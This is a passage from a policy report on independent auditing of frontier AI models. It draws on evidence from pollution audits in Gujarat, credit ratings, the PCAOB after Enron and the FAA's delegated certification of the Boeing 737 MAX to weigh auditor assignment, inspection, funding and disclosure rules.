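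The regulator already had a fair idea of which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it suspected of polluting most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated, from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

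Random back-checks make every auditor expect a check, whereas inspections should find the most dangerous plants. An AI authority could choose some of its checks at random and direct the rest at the developers or models that worry its staff. It shouldn't let staff choose every target, because an official could spare a future employer. The experiment did not test for this risk.

### Bias that experts do not notice

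Much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough. Unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading, an auditor making these judgements can favour the client without realising it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this unconscious bias "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

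Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people with a link to an interested party said publicly with what they judged privately. The private judgements were biased in the same direction as the public statements, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. If so, accuracy pay of the kind used in Gujarat and the penalties in the honesty condition may both improve auditors' judgements less than their measurements.

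Experienced professionals can also be swayed by who hires them. In US courts, psychologists and psychiatrists assess how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and those hired by the prosecution often see more risk than those hired by the defence. Court records cannot show whether being hired by one side causes this difference, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this selection problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic experts to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales, and deceived some into believing that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

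The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen "prosecution" expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen "defence" expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with no gap. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased when the researchers later sent them their scores for comparison.

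This result shows a limit of random assignment. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study had neither chosen their side nor been chosen by it, yet many still favoured the side they thought they were working for. An AI auditor drawn by lot could likewise come to feel that it works for the developer, particularly after months in the developer's offices. If an authority signed the contract, paid the fee and received the report, the auditor's client would be the authority instead. The authority could also hide the developer's name from some graders, such as specialists who judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a toxin, because they do not need to know whose model wrote it.

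In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up laboratory markets, varied who could hire and fire the auditor, and counted how often auditors broke the independence rules. Auditors broke them less often when investors, rather than managers, held that power. Researchers in a laboratory know the truth and can count every violation, but the stakes are tiny compared with a frontier developer's contract. The benefit could be smaller if officials appointed AI auditors centrally, as some proposals suggest, because officials, unlike investors, would not have their own money at risk if an auditor were lenient.

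### From factory chimneys to AI models

None of these experiments involved AI auditors. The Gujarat result applies best to the parts of an AI audit that someone else can measure again. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 fixed weapons questions to Halden 2 and reports five usable answers. If a back-checker runs the same questions on the same version of the model and gets 60, the difference is too large to be chance. Repeating a model test can be a better check than taking a second pollution reading, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day while a stored copy of a model stays the same. The developer would have to keep that copy, with the surrounding software and settings, until the back-check was over.

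Back-checks work much less well for judgements on which honest experts differ. Suppose that 5% of audit reports are false and that back-checks contradict 80% of those. If back-checks also contradict 1% of honest reports, about 81% of the contradicted reports are false. If they contradict 20% of honest reports because experts disagree, only about 17% of the contradicted reports are false, and an authority that punished every contradiction would mostly punish honest auditors. Accuracy pay would have a similar flaw, because auditors would earn most by guessing what the back-checker was likely to think. The authority could still ask the two auditors to explain their disagreement, and treat a missing test or an altered record as misconduct.

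The small number of frontier developers also makes random assignment and random back-checks less effective. Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If Halden had three AI auditors and assigned them at random, a developer would get the same one again a third of the time, or half the time if one of the others had to step aside because it had sold the developer consulting work. Random back-checks would be too rare to deter anyone. If six developers each had one audit a year and the authority repeated 20% of them, an auditor with two clients would have a 64% chance of neither audit being checked. But with so few audits, the authority could repeat part of every one, which Gujarat's regulator could not easily have done for thousands of readings.

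Yearly draws may also be too frequent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Learning a frontier AI developer's business probably takes more work than learning a textile factory's, which is a reason to prefer a single term of, say, three years.

An authority could not repeat the Gujarat trial on six developers, because three in each group would be far too few to separate the effect of new rules from chance. It could experiment on individual audit tasks instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. They used back-checks instead, because pollution already varies on its own. Rahman's proposal is practical with software. An authority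 could give several audit teams copies of a model, some with a planted flaw, and tell only some teams that the developer was their client. The share of flaws each group reported would measure both competence and bias, at least for the kinds of flaw the authority knows how to plant.

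## Statistical studies of audit, rating and inspection markets

Governments rarely let economists randomise the rules of an audit scheme, so most evidence on auditors comes from the records of existing markets. These records cover far more audits than the Gujarat trial did. But the researchers did not decide who faced competition or who paid, and they seldom know what an honest auditor would have reported, so the reliability of each study depends on the comparison it uses.

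### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves car emissions tests to licensed private firms, mostly repair shops, and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Shops cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, comparing facilities by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles.

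One study of car inspections found that each extra rival inspection station raised a car's chance of passing by just under 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each rival turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Areas with many testing facilities might have high pass rates for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. The researchers also compared older and newer cars, because the state's rules made it easier to hide faults in older ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored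 fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The state allowed two incomplete self-checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars. Nearby competitors raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

The study's main weakness is that nobody measured the cars' true condition, so the researchers had to infer cheating from pass rates. Other evidence supports the inference. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sudden drop in the number of results at the legal limit, similar to the suspicious cluster of readings in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

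These shops were lenient more to protect their repair business than to keep the test fee. Owners of failed cars were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a typical car could bring in thousands of dollars of work. Consulting could give an AI auditor a similar incentive. Bennett and colleagues also found that new shops responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones did, probably because they had to build up a clientele quickly. An AI authority could therefore recheck the work of newly accredited auditors more often, and require a tamper-proof log of every test run. Inspections alone did not stop the leniency in New York, where officials carried out nearly 7,000 checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

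### What factory auditors report

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct covering matters such as working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what predicts the number of violations auditors report, using nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when they had visited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

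These results do not show how many violations the auditors missed. A supplier that pays for its own audit may run a better factory, a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed them, and brands may send their best auditors to their worst suppliers. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if they are recorded in the data.

The findings on training and repeat visits are still useful for design because they concern the people on the audit team. An accreditor could approve named auditors as well as firms. An authority that gave a firm a three-year term could also require it to replace some of the team each year.

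### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating is one of the few markets where researchers can compare ratings before and after a change in who pays for them. Investors once bought ratings by subscription. Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase occurred only on bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

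This comparison rests on one switch by one agency, and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies predicted defaults relatively better and earlier after they began to charge issuers. Issuer fees could both inflate ratings and make them more informative, since a larger fee can pay for better analysis but also gives the agency more to lose if the issuer leaves.

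Charging investors for ratings also creates a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that raters leaned towards the positions of their investor clients, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. If an AI company's customers paid for audits, those already dependent on its model might likewise want it to keep its certificate.

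### The rating board that never opened

The conflict of interest did the most harm in the market for mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the rating agencies a lot of repeat business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received a top rating that year. Moody's employees testified that the firm became more concerned with revenue and market share after it went public. Frontier AI auditing also has a few large clients, so it resembles this market more than the bond market of the 1970s.

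In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that was similar to Gujarat's remedy. A board with an investor majority would assign an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still pay the agency but could not choose it. Opponents feared that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

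The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed that July, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study the proposed board and then adopt it or something better. SEC staff published the study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013 but never set up an assignment system. A legislature that wants random assignment of AI auditors should therefore write the assignment rule and its starting date into the statute, because a regulator with discretion may never act.

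### How Enron led to the PCAOB

For company accounts, Congress let clients keep choosing and paying their auditors, but created a permanent body to inspect auditors. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Audit firms then largely supervised themselves by reviewing one another. Deloitte had given Andersen a clean report, which Andersen announced a month after the bankruptcy.

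After a second large fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to audit clients and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation with public powers. In the honesty condition, the consulting ban lowers *R*, and the PCAOB raises *p* and *L*. Clients still pay their auditors and can replace them.

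Any firm, US or foreign, must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a company listed in the US. The PCAOB can remove firms that neglect their duties, and its *All Auditor Updates* (2026) records that in November it warned 97 firms that they faced withdrawal of their registration. The PCAOB also writes auditing standards, which take effect only if the SEC approves them.

PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They examine parts of selected audits and ask whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. A serious failure goes into Part I.A of a public report. Such a finding means that the auditor lacked grounds for approving the company's accounts, though the accounts may still have been correct. Criticism of the firm's general quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem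 within a year.

This kind of inspection would suit an AI authority, since inspectors could examine an auditor's records of prompts, results and reasoning without repeating the whole audit. But they would have to keep their choice of audits secret. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, partly through former PCAOB staff it had hired. It used the lists to improve its files before the inspections, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC.

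The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. Its penalties for audit work came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the previous year's total but above the recent five-year average, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The law keeps cases confidential until they end, as Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes, so an auditor can keep signing opinions without investors knowing it is under investigation.

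### Who pays for the PCAOB

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the accounting support fee, a levy on listed companies and brokers. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which cover the cost of processing their paperwork. An audit firm therefore cannot threaten the PCAOB's income by leaving or complaining.

Listed companies accounted for $280.3 million of the $306 million levy for 2026 and brokers for $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Each listed company's share depends on its average market value over the previous year, and the smallest companies pay nothing. If the paying companies were worth $70 trillion in total, a company worth $700 billion would pay 1% of the $280.3 million, or about $2.8 million.

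The PCAOB does not control its own budget, even though a levy funds it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that began in March 2025 with an outline from the PCAOB. SEC staff gave guidance, examined a preliminary budget and sent it back with comments in November. The PCAOB adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved both budget and levy in January. Under sequestration, a system of automatic federal spending cuts, the White House budget office also required the PCAOB to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million.

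### Whether inspections improved audits

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, some of them in countries whose governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused inspectors, such as China, differ from others in many ways, but the companies compared were subject to the same US listing rules.

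DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in auditors' internal control audits, those auditors later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls and charged higher fees. The increase in adverse opinions came mainly at clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that auditors were finding real problems and not just protecting themselves.

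Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies whose audits were first affected by inspections at different times and found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising earnings after the inspections began. This is what one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. Trust is only indirect evidence of audit quality, though, and other parts of the 2002 reforms took effect in the same years.

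The regime also reduced the number of auditors. In an earlier study, *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the act, and these tended to be worse than those that stayed. An AI authority might also accept losing weak auditors, but it would start with far fewer firms and would need to keep most of the good ones.

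These studies support giving an AI authority the power to inspect auditors, even where clients still pay the auditors. They cannot show how much inspections would improve AI audits, because inspectors of financial auditors could judge the work against decades of agreed standards.

### The latest inspection results

*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025.

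| Group of audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. These rates therefore do not describe the average audit, and they could change if inspectors picked audits differently, even if auditors' work stayed the same.

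The fall in the Big Four's deficiency rates has drawn suspicion. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 6,000 probability that a fall as large as EY's latest one would arise by chance. It suggests that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC may have removed findings that staff had proposed. It also notes that the four firms' reports had the same date in 2025 but were dated up to nine weeks apart in 2026. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

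The fuller results published in October make favouritism towards the Big Four a less likely explanation, because the rate also fell steeply at smaller US firms. The results are consistent with a general improvement in US audits, but also with inspectors becoming more lenient across the board. Abroad, the global networks' member firms did slightly worse. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* likewise reports more problems in a survey of audit regulators from 52 jurisdictions, though the survey covers different inspections.

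The longer record also suggests that the deficiency rate depends partly on the inspectors. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives a Big Four rate of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Audits may have become much worse and then much better, but a new chair who promised stricter oversight had also taken over in 2022. An authority that wants a reliable trend should have inspectors examine a random sample of audits each year by fixed criteria, and report the results separately from those for audits they choose as risky.

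### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The SEC, under a new chair appointed by President Trump, could still change the PCAOB without new legislation.

PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that in January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair, along with three other new members, leaving only one member of the previous board. It notes that such changes have happened before when the presidency changed hands. The SEC dismissed an earlier chair in 2021, under President Biden. The 2002 act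 let the SEC remove members only for good cause until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

The PCAOB's budget fell from about $400 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the levy fell by nearly a fifth. The 2026 budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports a planned fall in staff from 864 to 817. According to King & Spalding, a law firm that advises audit firms, Atkins defended close control of the budget as a check on the PCAOB's power and said the levy "functions as a tax". That is a fair argument for some outside control, since companies cannot refuse to pay, but the same control lets an administration that dislikes strict inspections underfund them.

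The new board is also changing how the PCAOB works. Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky more, which could let inspectors examine more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This change could also let a firm steer inspectors away from its worst work. The board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its office for investors, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

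Audit firms want to keep some rules. The SEC is also considering looser audit requirements for companies, and Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Stigler would have expected them to defend rules that oblige companies to buy their services. AI auditors could likewise lobby for mandatory audits, but not necessarily for strict inspection of their own work.

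In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its levy has protected it from the audit firms and from Congress's annual spending bills, but not from the officials who approve its budget and choose its board. An AI authority with the same kind of levy would be just as exposed. A legislature could protect it better by writing a formula for its minimum budget into the statute, so that any cut below the minimum would require a new law. The legislature should also copy the PCAOB's duty to publish every inspection report. The PCAOB's new board cannot repeal that duty, and without it outsiders could not have questioned the 2025 results.

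## The aviation record: certification delegated to manufacturers

In US aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, whereas company auditors work for a different firm from the one they examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before anyone can sell it, has let manufacturers' employees act on its behalf for more than 50 years. US airlines became extremely safe over that period. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

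### Three certificates

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can reliably build copies of that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A certificate for Halden 2 would resemble a type certificate. Copies of software don't vary the way aircraft do, but an authority might still want to confirm that the version on sale is the one the auditors tested.

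To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that it complies with each. It then runs the tests and analyses. Delegation allows an employee of the manufacturer to review the evidence and find, on the FAA's behalf, that the design complies.

A manufacturer can also amend an old certificate. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and the MAX, the twelfth model derived from it, in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this route let Boeing leave out a system that ranks warnings for the pilots, which new aircraft types have commonly had since 1982. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive.

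### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA used to appoint engineers individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own staff. Boeing appointed the members of its unit, called "authorized representatives", with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between these representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the engineers received.

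An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the honesty condition, because the FAA could impose a large *L* on an individual. In practice the FAA seldom did so, and in one case it took more than three years to drop a designee whose work had concerned it.

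Delegation saves the FAA time and staff, and manufacturers' engineers know their products best. In 2018, according to FAA data, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff. About 24 of the staff were engineers, or roughly one for every 60 representatives, and they also had their own certification work.

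The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep novel or safety-critical features for itself. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, though these figures count minor and vital tasks equally. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), as quoted by the House Committee, found that the FAA first kept and later delegated the safety documents for the software behind both crashes.

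### What the software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

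In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain later logged several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches the crew had used to regain control. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people. An AI authority that relies on incident reports should therefore ask how people stopped a failure as well as what its symptoms were.

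### What the FAA was told

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Committee identified four authorized representatives who knew about the test. It found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to do so.

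In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the meeting had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that the name was reserved for internal use in the minutes.

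Some representatives did raise the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS could act on false data if a single sensor failed, and one asked in 2016 whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed both concerns, the second because they saw "no real requirement violation", and nobody passed either concern to the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the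 request.

Yet the inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, while the engineers responsible for certification had not, Courthouse News reported. The international panel also found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted, according to Reuters.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI model, because developers keep adjusting models while others test them. An authority could require a single log of every change, open to its testers and the officials who decide on certification. It could also compare digital fingerprints of the tested files and the released version. This would show that an undisclosed change had been made, but not whether it was dangerous.

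In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's ODA structure did not give its members enough independence. An AI developer could likewise answer every question in a certification scheme and still omit the most important fact. The duty to disclose should therefore cover any result that casts doubt on a safety assumption, even if no rule specifically requires reporting it.

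### Pressure inside Boeing and the FAA

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two executives who ran the MAX programme told congressional staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. The international panel also found signs of "undue pressures". According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS.

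An authorized representative has even more to lose than an outside auditor. The auditor may have other clients, but the representative's salary, promotion and pension depend on the company under review. A representative who delays a profitable aircraft also disappoints colleagues, who may believe it is safe.

The House Committee documents cases in which the FAA's own managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of safety staff replied, though, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

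Fines were too small to change Boeing's incentives. In a 2015 settlement that covered 13 enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of Boeing's gross profit over roughly the period of the violations, which exceeded $80 billion.

In the House report, Democratic staff blame the crashes partly on regulatory capture. That is a political committee's judgement, and the inspector general's summary instead emphasises weak guidance, poor communication and overstretched engineers. Both explanations have support. Managers who overrule their own experts at a company's request fit the description of capture. But the certification engineers didn't know about the redesign, so they couldn't have objected to it however independent they were.

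### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit. The FAA also assigns advisers whom members can contact directly. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with a member's work, for instance by harassing the member or assigning conflicting duties. Applicants must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and they also face a penalty if they knowingly fail to do so. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features.

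These measures address specific failures on the MAX, and an AI statute could copy most of them. Commercial pressure can still weaken them. The act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When two more MAX models were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

The act also created an expert panel to review how manufacturers such as Boeing use delegation. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and Aviation News says it condemned Boeing's implementation of that culture as "inadequate and confusing". The panel thought Boeing had improved its ODA unit by reorganising it. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who goes on furlough, according to Patient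 Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the interference takes the form of a slightly smaller pay rise, which a manager can justify in many ways. If AI developers' employees ever made findings for an authority, the authority could set their pay and recover the cost from the developer. It could also guarantee them another job if the developer dismissed them.

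The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both), according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Earlier reforms had moved slowly, and the Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit as open. One is to update the rule on amended designs to cover new technology in old aircraft, which was the MAX's central problem.

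### What the FAA took back and returned

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022, but it never withdrew Boeing's ODA authorisation as a whole. According to HSToday, the FAA also made the compliance findings on the MAX's design changes itself when it recertified the aircraft in November 2020.

Taking work back did not guarantee an independent result. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during that recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI authority should therefore choose the testers and also keep its test questions and procedures away from the developer.

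In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 of the jets a month. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it fined Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident, American Machinist reports, and let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again. Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). By the summer of 2026 the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

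On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue these certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) based the decision on eight months of data in which its own inspectors and Boeing's had reported comparable production quality. It said its inspectors would spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

Alternating weeks was a sensible trial and took less work than checking every aircraft twice. It could have revealed a large difference in common faults, but was unlikely to reveal one in rare faults. If each side checked 160 aircraft and one in 500 had a serious fault, each side would have a 73% chance of never seeing one. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, so its inspectors had a strong reason to be careful. Occasional unannounced checks after the handover would test whether they stay careful.

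The trial concerned the last check on each finished aircraft. That check could not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because every MAX matched the approved design in that respect. The trial is therefore weak evidence for delegating judgements about a new design. An AI authority could use the same method to decide whether a developer may run routine tests on minor updates, while keeping decisions about new models to itself.

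### Who pays aviation regulators

The FAA does not charge US manufacturers for certifying a design. Most of its money comes from a trust fund financed by aviation taxes, including a 7.5% tax on domestic air fares and taxes on fuel. For fiscal year 2024, the fund supplied about 95% of the agency's $12.7 billion operations budget. Most of that budget was for air traffic control, and about 14% was for safety regulation. Congress has repeatedly barred the FAA from introducing new user fees unless a law specifically authorizes them.

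The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) charges applicants for its work. Fees and charges bring in roughly two-thirds of its budget, and much of the rest comes from the EU. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gets nearly all its income from charges on the companies it regulates, with some government grants for particular tasks.

The MAX shows that tax funding alone does not make a regulator independent. Boeing could not punish the FAA by withholding a fee, but FAA managers still deferred to it. Tax funding may even have encouraged delegation, because Congress did not automatically give the FAA more engineers when Boeing submitted a new aircraft. An agency that bills for its work can hire more staff when the work increases, if the law lets it keep the fees and recruit quickly.

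The EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did, but that doesn't show that fees make a regulator bolder. China and Canada also grounded it before the FAA, and none of these authorities had to restrict its own country's leading manufacturer. EASA also relies on manufacturers' approved design organisations for much of the detailed checking, so fees haven't removed the need to trust companies.

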